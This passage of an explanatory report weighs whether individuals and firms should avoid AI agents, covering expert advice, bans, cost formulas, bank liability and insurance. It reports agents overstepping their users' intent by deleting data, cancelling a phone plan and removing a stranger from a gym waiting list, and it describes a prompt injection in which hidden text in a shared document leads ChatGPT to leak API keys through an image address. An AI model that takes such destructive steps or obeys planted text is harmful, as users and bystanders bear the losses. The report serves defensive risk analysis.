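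Thurrott had already extended Gartner's warning to individuals, suggesting that avoiding AI browsers might be their best option for now, partly because none at the time automated tasks well and people who avoided them gave up little. That reason weakens as the products improve, whether or not their security does.

Some experts use AI heavily but withhold the access that would make a hijacking harmful. The programmer Herb Sutter writes in a post carried by bubbles.town that he uses language models every day but does not yet trust agents with his credentials. He is waiting for a new generation of models whose architecture lets defenders catch up.

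The computer security office at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is more relaxed. Its article for staff, *Computer Security*, mentions a security researcher who lost all their emails when an agent went too far, but the office writes that it does not want to scare people away. It advises staff to limit what an agent can access, give it precise tasks, check the results and be ready to stop it at once. Staff remain fully accountable for what their agents do, and should talk to their managers before giving an agent any capability that could affect the accelerators or detectors.

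AI developers give cautious advice about their own products too. *OODA Loops and Setec Astronomy* (2025), a blog post, relays advice from OpenAI's security chief to use the company's browser agent in logged-out mode and to watch it while it works. An agent in logged-out mode can't act inside the user's accounts, so using an AI browser in the safest way means giving up much of what distinguishes it from a chatbot with web search. OpenClaw's developers tell owners to start with the least access that works. This advice is more credible because it discourages people from using the products fully, but it also helps the developers shift the blame to users if something goes wrong.

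### Schneier's case for caution

Bruce Schneier argues bluntly for caution in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), which discusses an attack that the researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated on ChatGPT. The attacker shares a document with the victim's Google Drive. It looks like a company policy on meetings, but it contains a 300-word prompt in white text at the smallest font size. When the victim asks ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting, the hidden prompt instructs it to search the Drive for API keys and add them to the web address of an image. Loading the image sends the keys to the attacker.

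Schneier wrote that such an attack should make everyone "stop and really think before deploying any AI agents". He added, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He considers any AI that may receive untrusted input vulnerable, and believes most people developing the technology pretend the problem doesn't exist.

That October, in a passage Willison (2025) quotes, he and Barath Raghavan explained why they expected the usual fixes to fail. If developers mark off untrusted text with special characters, attackers can include the same characters. If developers rank some instructions above others, attackers can claim the higher rank. If developers add a second model, attackers can target that one too. Memory makes the problem worse, because a summary of a poisoned conversation may include the malicious text, and deleting the memory also deletes the context the agent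 needs.

The evidence on role confusion and forged permissions supports the first two objections. The objection to a second model is too broad, because an attacker who fools the second model in CaMeL gains much less, at least in tasks that the agent can plan in advance. Schneier's claim that no systems are secure was therefore fair for general-purpose agents but too strong for narrow ones.

His emphasis has shifted since then. In February 2026 he and three co-authors described prompt injection as only the first step of a longer attack. Schneier on Security's *Essays* (2026), a list of his articles, gives the later steps, which include gaining more privileges, staying in the system and moving to other systems. This view of the attack gives defenders several places to stop it, even after planted text has fooled the agent. He has also reported on how much better Anthropic's Opus 5 resists injection.

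By the summer, Bruce Schneier was writing more about agents that go wrong without being attacked. He and Raghavan compare them to genies, which grant wishes literally. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to save money on a phone plan and cancels the plan. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) distinguishes this from prompt injection, because the user and the agent are both trying to get the task done. The essay proposes measuring how far an agent's actions depart from what the user meant. Such a score would help people choose between agents, but it is much harder to establish what a user meant than whether a file left the computer.

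Schneier also wants the law to hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does. He argues, in a passage that TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes with approval, that companies would otherwise have a perverse incentive to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI, because using AI would free them from responsibility for mistakes. Under such a rule, people could keep using agents but would have to pay for harm to others, such as the person who lost their place on the gym's waiting list.

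None of this advice calls for avoiding agentic software. In another 2026 essay, Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect mixed teams of humans and AIs to be the most successful.

### The case against bans

The most common objection to bans is that employees will use agents anyway and hide it. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* describes employees who install OpenClaw at work and connect it to company email, cloud storage and customer records. The agent may have had access to live data for weeks before the security team finds it. Adversa cites data from the security firm CrowdStrike showing unapproved installations of OpenClaw on company computers. Adversa argues that if a company bans OpenClaw, employees will switch to a similar tool. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security, quoted by TechNewsWorld, says employees also try new tools at home first and bring the habit to work.

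The CrowdStrike data show that unapproved use exists. They don't show that bans cause it, because employees also install unapproved software at companies that have no ban. Even if a ban does push some use out of sight, it can still reduce the total risk. Let $h$ be the share of use that continues in secret after a ban, and let $r$ be how many times riskier secret use is than open use. The ban reduces the risk if

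$$h \times r < 1$$

If a quarter of the use continues and is three times as risky, the total risk falls by a quarter. If half of it continues, the total rises by half. Goss's statement that unapproved tools carry far greater risks concerns only $r$, the relative risk, but the argument also depends on $h$, the share of use that continues. Many companies couldn't measure that share, since 47% of the organisations in the EMA survey lacked a reliable inventory of their agents.

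Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* makes the fullest case against Gartner and adds a more practical objection. Companies already have agents in software they can't easily give up, such as Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom. "You can ban Comet and Atlas, but you cannot ban Microsoft", it argues. The definition of an AI browser causes a similar problem because, as Thurrott points out, it covers Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows. Google has since added an agent to Chrome, so a company that took "all AI browsers" literally would have to block the world's most popular browser. In practice, it would have to keep the browsers and switch off their agent features.

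But agents aren't safe just because they are already in office software. The EchoLeak flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which a list of banned browsers would not have covered. If anything, the presence of agents in office software is a reason to extend controls to it.

Opponents of bans also argue that companies can manage agents with their existing security practices. The Five Eyes agencies largely agree. They want organisations to treat AI security as part of ordinary cyber security, because AI systems run on the same networks and face many of the same threats. But they warn that rules designed for people don't always work for agents, and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. Existing practices seem well suited to handling stolen tokens and excessive permissions, which caused most of the large thefts described earlier. They are less suited to handling an agent that uses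 a legitimate permission for a purpose its user never intended.

Many of the critics have a commercial interest in selling security products, and a company that successfully banned agents would have less need for them. Javvad Malik, who told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable, works for KnowBe4, which sells security training. Adversa sells AI security, and the Security Boulevard article recommends several security vendors by name.

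Yet vendors can also profit from a ban. Palo Alto Networks' *AI and the New Browser Security Landscape* promotes a browser extension that finds AI browsers employees use against company policy. Gartner sells advice whether or not companies impose a ban. Government agencies don't sell products, but people blame them more readily for breaches than for work that took longer than necessary, so they have a reason to err on the side of caution.

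### Whether a browser ban transfers to other agents

The Security Boulevard article argues that every threat on Gartner's list comes from agents in general, not browsers, so blocking browsers doesn't address the cause. If that is right, it supports a wider ban as much as no ban. It is more useful to ask which of Gartner's reasons apply to which products.

Concerns about cloud data apply to any AI service that runs on another company's computers, including an ordinary chatbot. Planted text is a danger for every agent that reads outside material. An AI browser is distinctive because it combines the open web with every account the user is signed in to, so it can have all three parts of the lethal trifecta without special setup. OpenClaw has the same combination once its owner connects email and messaging, which is consistent with Gartner's harsh verdict on it. A coding agent in a sandbox without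 passwords or internet access lacks most of this combination, as does an assistant that only reads a newsletter mailbox.

Attack tests don't show that browser agents are the easiest to fool. In the Gray Swan competition, agents that called tools such as email were easier to hijack than agents that operated a screen. Coding agents also did far worse than browser agents in Anthropic's September tests, though the coding agents faced a much stronger attacker. These results don't offer much support for banning browser agents while leaving coding agents with broad access, so the case for such a ban has to rest on how much a hijacked browser agent can reach.

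Barr says another reason to treat browsers separately is that a website can identify an AI browser with a few lines of code, so criminals could show planted text only to visitors who use one. That would also hide the attack from scans of the public web.

### What counts as a low-risk task

Booking a gym class seems very low-risk, and Andrew could hardly have known that the booking system would let his agent remove a stranger from the waiting list. The agent at PocketOS was supposed to work only in a test environment, where mistakes normally do little harm. Both tasks looked harmless, and the damage depended on what each agent could access.

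This makes the agencies' rule against broad access more useful than their rule about tasks. A user can apply it by considering the worst the agent could do with its credentials, whatever its task. Summarising an inbox is low-risk if the agent has read-only access and no web connection, but not if it can also send mail. The user may still miss some risks, since a flaw in someone else's website can give an agent more power than its user knows about. The agencies' more detailed recommendations also focus more on what an agent can do than on its task, since they classify individual actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

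AI Village's *Agents Are Powertools* argues that people will give an agent full access to their email and expect it not to delete everything, because they would never need to spell that out to another person. It doubts that extra security layers can solve this problem. A sandbox, for example, protects the computer but not the mailbox. The paper recommends treating agents as power tools that people should be trained to use.

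Training users would help, but simple permissions are more effective than the argument implies. An agent without permission to delete can't empty a mailbox, even if it misunderstands the request. The difficulty is greatest when the task requires the dangerous permission, such as deleting old mail. A trained user could then have the agent move the messages to the bin, and check them before emptying it.

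### When the advice would lapse

| Adviser | Audience | Advice | Condition for relaxing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Companies | Block AI browsers | Companies can manage the risks adequately |
| Sutter | Himself | Withhold credentials from agents | Models have better architectures |
| Five Eyes agencies | Organisations | Low-risk tasks, no broad access | Security practices, evaluations and standards mature |
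| Australian Signals Directorate | Individuals | The same, with human approval | None stated |
| CERN | Staff | Tight control, consult managers on critical systems | None stated |

None of these conditions comes with a test for whether it has been met. Under Gartner's advice, a bank with a large security team might conclude that it already manages the risks adequately, while a five-person firm might never reach that point. The Five Eyes agencies' condition applies to a general assumption that agents may behave unexpectedly, and the agencies don't say that organisations may give agents sensitive tasks once the condition is met.

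Sutter's condition is more definite, but it could keep him waiting even if training and screening made successful attacks on his agent extremely rare. Developers have greatly reduced attack success rates with these methods, but without giving models the built-in boundary between instructions and data that he requires.

Better attack tests would help advisers set clearer conditions. The Five Eyes agencies warn that current test results can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real use, so they ask researchers for better evaluations. Until these exist, an organisation waiting for standards to mature will find it hard to tell when that has happened.

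### How much expert agreement counts

Gartner, the security agencies, Schneier and most of their critics disagree about bans, but they accept that text can mislead an agent and that somebody has to control what it is allowed to access. This agreement deserves considerable weight because experiments by separate groups support it, and anyone can repeat them.

Their agreement is much weaker evidence of how often users suffer losses. The Five Eyes guidance explains risks through hypothetical scenarios and gives no loss rates. Six agencies signed it, but they wrote it together, so it counts as one careful opinion rather than six independent findings. The agencies acknowledge that information on threats to agents is still incomplete. Sutter has run an anonymous poll asking people about agent-caused harm they had seen or heard about first-hand, but people with a bad experience are more likely to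 answer such a poll.

Advisers also draw on the same few incidents. The Australian advice to individuals was a response to the gym case. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) begins with the gym case, the PocketOS deletion and the Hugging Face break-in. Raghavan and Schneier write that the gym agent got its user into a full class by cancelling other people's reservations, but the ABC reported only one cancelled place on a waiting list.

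## Weighing the costs and benefits of avoiding agents

Avoiding agents has a cost too, because somebody still has to do the work another way. An agent is worth using if what it saves in a year exceeds the added expected loss plus the cost of the safeguards:

$$B > \sum_i \Delta p_i L_i + C$$

Here $B$ is the value of the work the agent saves compared with the best alternative, which may be doing the task by hand or using ordinary software such as a mail filter. Each $i$ is one kind of harm, such as a hijacking, a mistaken deletion or a stolen token. $\Delta p_i$ is how much the agent raises the yearly probability of that harm, and $L_i$ is what the harm costs. $C$ covers the subscription, the set-up and the time the user spends checking the agent's work.

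Even without good values for the probabilities, the formula is useful in reverse. If one serious loss $L$ outweighs all the others, the agent breaks even at a yearly probability of

$$p^* = \frac{B - C}{L}$$

The user then only has to judge whether the true probability is above or below $p^*$, which is often much easier than estimating it.

### An inbox assistant for one person

If an assistant saves its user three hours a week and the user values an hour at \$25, it is worth \$3,900 a year before the cost of safeguards. If the worst loss it can cause is \$10,000, it breaks even when the yearly probability of that loss is 39%. Nothing in the attack tests, web scans or incident reports suggests that two in five users suffer such a loss each year, so this user should probably go ahead. If the assistant can reach \$200,000, for instance because the user is signed in to a savings account, the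 break-even probability falls to about 2%. The true probability may well be lower than that too, but the user would be relying on a guess with much less room for error.

The answer also depends on how much time the agent really saves:

| Assumption | Yearly benefit | Break-even, \$10,000 at risk | Break-even, \$200,000 at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours saved a week | \$3,900 | 39% | 2.0% |
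| The same, minus \$500 for the subscription and checking | \$3,400 | 34% | 1.7% |
| One hour saved a week | \$1,300 | 13% | 0.65% |
| Twenty minutes saved a week | \$433 | 4.3% | 0.22% |

The third row could describe someone whose free mail filter already handles newsletters and saves two of the three hours, so only the remaining hour counts as a benefit of the agent.

It is better to apply the formula to each permission than to the agent as a whole. Suppose letting the assistant send mail, as well as read it, saves another 15 minutes a week, worth \$325 a year, and adds half a percentage point to the probability of the worst loss. If \$10,000 is at risk, the permission adds \$50 a year in expected losses and is worth granting. If \$200,000 is at risk, it adds \$1,000, and the user is better off keeping the assistant but withholding the permission.

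### A company that could fail

Another example, again using only assumed figures, is an accounting firm with 20 employees and \$500,000 in assets. An agent that reads client records and answers email saves each employee two hours a week. At \$40 an hour, the savings total \$83,200 a year. The agent also raises the yearly probability of a serious breach by one percentage point, and such a breach would cost the firm \$600,000 and its clients another \$1.4 million.

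The added expected loss is 1% of \$2 million, or \$20,000. The firm still has a net gain of \$63,200 a year, even with its clients' losses counted in full. But there are two reasons not to trust this result.

First, the firm can't survive the breach. An average over many firms describes the return to an investor with shares in all of them, because the survivors' gains offset the failures, but a single firm has no other firms' gains to offset its own failure. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the firm has a $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, chance of getting through ten years without a breach. It therefore runs roughly a one in ten risk of closing within the decade to save each employee two hours a week. A household has the same problem if an agent can access its life savings.

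Second, the firm's clients bear most of the expected loss. The owners can lose at most the \$500,000 they have in the firm, so their expected loss is \$5,000 a year. Clients bear \$14,000, and the firm's unpaid creditors bear the remaining \$1,000. An owner who looks only at the firm's accounts will therefore take more risk than the clients would accept, and the clients get little or none of the saved time.

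A firm can set a ceiling on the added probability of a loss it couldn't survive, say 0.1% a year, and choose the most valuable arrangement that stays below it. This is more workable than refusing every risk of ruin, since firms already run such risks from fire, fraud and losing their largest client. Suppose that without access to client records the agent saves half as much time, worth \$41,600 a year, and can do at most \$50,000 of damage. At the same 1% probability, the firm's expected gain is \$41,100. That is \$22,100 less than with full access, but the agent can no longer bankrupt the firm. Many owners would accept the difference as an insurance premium.

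### How much time agents save

Most of the well-known trials of AI at work did not test agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, a 2026 study of Claude Code, reviews this literature and finds that every study examined code completion or a conversational assistant. One of these studies found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant became 14 to 15% more productive on average, and novices 34%. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes the largest trial of programmers, which covered 4,867 people at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Their output rose by 26% on average, but senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

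A 26% rise in output would let someone do 40 hours of work in about 32. Saving three hours a week, as in the first example, requires a gain of only about 8%. But the 26% figure is for programming with an assistant that suggests code, and it doesn't measure how much time an agent saves on email.

A smaller trial had the opposite result. In 2025 the research organisation METR studied sixteen experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, and AI tools made them 19% slower. If an agent had the same effect on someone who does ten hours of such work a week, they would lose 1.9 hours a week, worth about \$2,470 a year at \$25 an hour. They would be better off avoiding the agent even if it posed no security risk.

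Agents in late 2026 are far more capable than the tools in that trial, so the slowdown may have disappeared or reversed. METR's February 2026 follow-up doesn't establish whether it has. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, METR warned that selection effects had distorted its result for newly recruited developers and called it "very weak evidence".

Developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time. Timing a few similar tasks with and without the agent would give a better figure for $B$ than estimating it from memory.

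Companies' own figures tend to measure how much they use agents rather than how much they benefit from them. *Vibe Coding* reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week that contain no human-written code. Stripe presumably wouldn't accept so many if they were useless, but the count doesn't account for the time engineers spend reviewing the changes or show how many of them Stripe would have paid a person to write.

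On this evidence, agents probably offer the largest gains in routine programming, so the case for avoiding them is weakest there and stronger for small household chores. A coding agent can also work on a copy of the project in a sandbox, whereas an email assistant has to read the real mailbox.

### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

People may be right to ignore warnings about agents even if the warnings are true. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made this argument about older security advice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, points out that everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it every day in time and effort, while only the few who would have become victims benefit. If the advice lowers the yearly probability of becoming a victim by $\Delta p$ and a victim suffers harm $H$, it is worth following only if

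$$\Delta \text{Cost} < \Delta p \cdot H$$

Herley's main example is the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and that each victim spent about ten hours sorting it out, which averages 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so even if the advice prevented all phishing, it would take users about 164 times as much time as it saved. He also criticises advisers for warning people about the worst case when usually nothing happens.

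The cost of following some of the advice on agents is a strong argument against it. Suppose that approving an agent's every step takes five minutes a day. At \$25 an hour, that costs about \$760 a year, so with \$10,000 at risk, the approvals would have to lower the probability of the loss by 7.6 percentage points to break even. The total risk is probably smaller than that, and tired users approve nearly everything anyway. Someone who would save \$3,900 a year with an agent would lose even more by giving it up.

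The argument is much weaker against advice that people need to follow only once. Connecting the mailbox with read-only access might take ten minutes of the user's time, worth about \$4. It pays for itself in the first year if it lowers the probability of a \$10,000 loss by 0.04 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to setting up a separate backup or a card with a low limit. However, a narrower permission is a continuing inconvenience if the user often needs what it blocks.

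Herley's calculation also depends on knowing the rate at which people become victims. He had an estimate for phishing, but there is no equivalent for agents. He would rightly object to advisers assuming the worst case, but they can't assume the rate is low either. Phishing victims are spread fairly evenly over time, whereas hijackings could come in bursts because copies of the same agent tend to fail together. A year with few incidents is therefore a less reliable guide to the average loss from agents than to the average loss from phishing.

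His users are also deciding mainly about harm to themselves. The person who lost their place on the gym's waiting list didn't get to weigh the time saved against the risk, and the accounting firm's clients wouldn't get to either.

Finally, Herley assumes that people mostly lose time rather than money, because banks refund them. His phishing result doesn't depend on this, because he repeats the calculation as if users bore all the losses. US phishing losses of \$60 million a year then come to only 33 cents for each of 180 million users. But refunds matter a great deal to a person whose agent has emptied their bank account.

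### Who pays when an agent loses money

US law limits what customers lose to fraud, and the limits depend on how the money left. Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a trade association of retail banks, sets them out:

| Payment | Most a customer can lose to an unauthorised payment | Problem with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer or debit card | \$50 if reported within two days of discovery, \$500 within 60 days, no limit after that | The customer may count as having authorised the payment |
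| Credit card | \$50, and usually nothing under the card networks' own rules | The same, but the customer can still dispute some purchases |
| Cryptocurrency | Unclear | The rules on bank transfers may not apply at all |

A payment that an agent makes against the customer's wishes may not count as "unauthorised". Under the US consumer finance regulator's official interpretation of the rule on bank transfers (CFPB, 2016), a customer who gives a card or login to someone else, such as a relative, is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the customer notifies the bank. The law firm Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), which says that the law presumes a transfer is authorised if the customer gave the agent payment credentials, even if the agent did something the customer never intended.

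It is less clear who bears the loss when an attacker hijacks the agent. The rule still protects a customer whose card or login a thief obtained through fraud or robbery. In a hijacking, however, the customer gave the credentials to the agent willingly, and the thief may never have held them. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members would benefit if customers bore the loss, treats this as an open question. Lande (2026), a lawyer who writes about banks, warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase what banks have to pay.

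Some banks are telling customers that they are liable for their AI agents' actions before the courts have settled the question. In 2009 Herley quoted Wells Fargo's guarantee to cover all money taken by "someone you haven't authorized". In November 2026 the bank told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). This is compatible with the old guarantee, which may not cover losses caused by an agent because the customer has authorised it. A post on a business blog, *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), lists Citi, PNC and Citizens as taking the same position. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are also moving to keep agents out of customers' accounts.

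These terms may not last. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether banks unfairly shift such losses to customers. Whatever the outcome, someone will have to establish what the customer told the agent to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Until this is settled, US users should assume that they bear the risk for money in any bank account an agent can reach, and a credit card is the safer way to let an agent pay. Goodwin observes that credit card rules let customers dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

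Users probably can't recover much from the agent's developer either. Miguel Fornés, a compliance manager at the privacy software company Surfshark, says that providers describe the technology as experimental in their terms and state that customers use it at their own risk, though he doesn't quote any of these terms. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many people would bring small claims. Legal fees can exceed the loss, and providers' terms often stop customers from suing as a group.

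### What insurance covers

A company can try to insure itself against a loss it couldn't survive. Whether an existing policy would cover it depends on the kind of policy and what the agent did.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their wording applies to AI, not adding exclusions. If an attacker uses an agent to steal data, the policy will probably treat it like any other theft. Coverage is less clear when an agent causes a loss using access the company deliberately gave it, because most policies are written for security events, such as intrusions, and here there may be none. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses the deletion at PocketOS as an example of this kind of loss. Some insurers may treat an agent's costly decision as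 a non-cyber event if the agent worked as designed.

General liability insurance, which covers harm to others, is moving towards excluding generative AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), they remove cover for different combinations of bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The last category usually includes defamation, so a company with such an exclusion might have to pay its own costs if its agent published an article like the one about the Matplotlib maintainer. The exclusions define generative AI broadly. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the definition includes any trained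 system that can create text or code, which covers the model in every agent discussed so far.

Nobody knows how many insurers use these exclusions. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a study of insurers' regulatory filings by the research institute RAND. A few insurers exclude AI, a few expressly cover it, and the largest group does not mention it. A policy that does not mention AI may still pay, but a dispute is more likely. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says insurers are adding AI exclusions to policies faster than they are adding AI cover. Her company sells insurers the evidence to price AI risk, so it gains if they see the current position as a problem.

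CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that for many US businesses, an activity they can't insure is in effect prohibited. This seems too strong for agents in 2026, because most policies don't mention them and companies use them anyway. But it fits the accounting firm well. If a policy covered the full \$2 million at a reasonable premium, the agent could no longer bankrupt the firm, which could again reasonably base its decision on expected value. The firm should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy pays when an agent with valid access deletes or leaks data and no attacker is involved. If the answer is no or unclear, the firm should limit the agent's access as though it had no insurance.

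### Risks that remain without agents

Someone who avoids agents still faces criminals who use AI. The FBI recorded \$893 million in AI-enabled fraud losses in the US in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is about \$3 for each of the roughly 270 million adults, although the total includes only reported losses and individual victims can lose far more. These frauds target people, for instance with a faked voice, so they work equally well on those who have never used an agent.

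Attackers also use AI to find flaws in software. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic's article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but because that share has held steady, the number they exploit has also roughly doubled. Many of the discoveries come from defenders, who look for flaws in order to fix them.

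Avoiding agents makes neither problem worse for a household. An inbox assistant doesn't fix flaws in the router, and automatic updates protect people whether or not they use an agent. Avoiding agents may help slightly, because agent programs also have flaws that need patching.

An organisation has more to lose than an individual by avoiding agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* warns that AI shortens the time defenders have between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks. The agency recommends using AI to prioritise patches, sort security alerts, and check source code. In one of its examples, an AI tool reviews each code change and flags a new feature that stores user input without validating it, a mistake the usual automatic checks would miss. A company that bans every use of AI agents gives up this kind of help while attackers are getting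 faster.

But a company can keep most of the benefit with a narrower ban. An agent that reviews code needs to read the code and write comments, but it doesn't need access to the company's email or permission to publish software. The agency also says that finding vulnerabilities doesn't improve security by itself, so a company that can't fix the flaws it already knows about gains little from finding more.

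Defensive agents carry risks of their own. They read phishing emails, logs and suspicious files, all of which an attacker can write. The agency also gives the example of a model with broad permissions that maps how an attacker could combine several small weaknesses to take over a network. That map would be extremely valuable to an attacker, so this agent needs tighter isolation than an ordinary office assistant. The agency wants a person to approve any action with a large impact.

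A small firm without security staff is more like a household, because it relies mostly on its software suppliers to find and fix flaws. Those suppliers can use AI for this whether or not the firm gives an agent access to its email.

### Findings that would change the answer

The advisers' conditions for relaxing their warnings lack tests, but the break-even formula suggests some.

The most useful finding would be a rate of serious losses per user. A vendor could follow a random sample of customers for a year and have outsiders confirm each loss. If none of $n$ customers suffers one, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

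$$\frac{3}{n}$$

so 3,000 customers without a serious loss would support a rate below 0.1%. This is far under the 2% at which the first example breaks even with \$200,000 at risk, and it matches the ceiling suggested for the accounting firm. The calculation assumes independent losses, which users of the same agent may not have, so the sample should cover several years and the vendor should also report its worst single day.

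Guaranteed separation of untrusted data would remove much of the reason to fear hijacking, though it wouldn't protect against ordinary mistakes or stolen tokens. CaMeL offers a limited version of this guarantee, but agents using it complete fewer tasks. To test a finished product, an independent team could plant any text it liked and try to make the product take an action or choose a recipient that the user hadn't authorised. The product would pass if the team never succeeded and the product still completed most of the tasks people buy it for.

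Reliable undo is worth more for mistakes, though it doesn't help with leaks. A company can test it by letting the agent delete a copy of the company's data and timing a full recovery from a backup the agent can't reach. If everything is back within an hour, $L$ for a deletion falls to about an hour's work.

A developer could accept liability for hijackings by promising in its terms to refund users' losses, up to the value of the accounts its agent can reach. Users could then check whether it pays. The promise would reduce users' losses and give the developer a strong reason to prevent hijackings. It might also make users careless, as any insurance can, and it wouldn't cover other people harmed by a hijacking unless the terms or the law included them.

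Other findings would strengthen the case for abstention:

- **A high loss rate.** If an agent saves an hour a week and can reach \$200,000, it breaks even at 0.65%. Evidence that more than about one in 150 such users lose that much in a year would be enough to reject it.
- **A mass hijacking.** If one planted message took over thousands of copies of a well-defended agent in a day, the quiet record so far would no longer be reassuring.
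- **No real time savings.** If trials of current agents found that people save nothing on a task once they have checked the results, even a tiny risk would be too much.
- **No refunds.** If courts ruled that a hijacked agent's transfers count as authorised, users would have to treat everything in a connected account as exposed.
- **No way to limit access.** If products stopped offering read-only access or separate accounts, users would have to choose between full access and none.

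The first two would be reasons to avoid mainly agents with broad access, and neither would rule out an agent that sorts public documents in a sandbox. The third would be a reason to avoid any agent, however well its owner had secured it.
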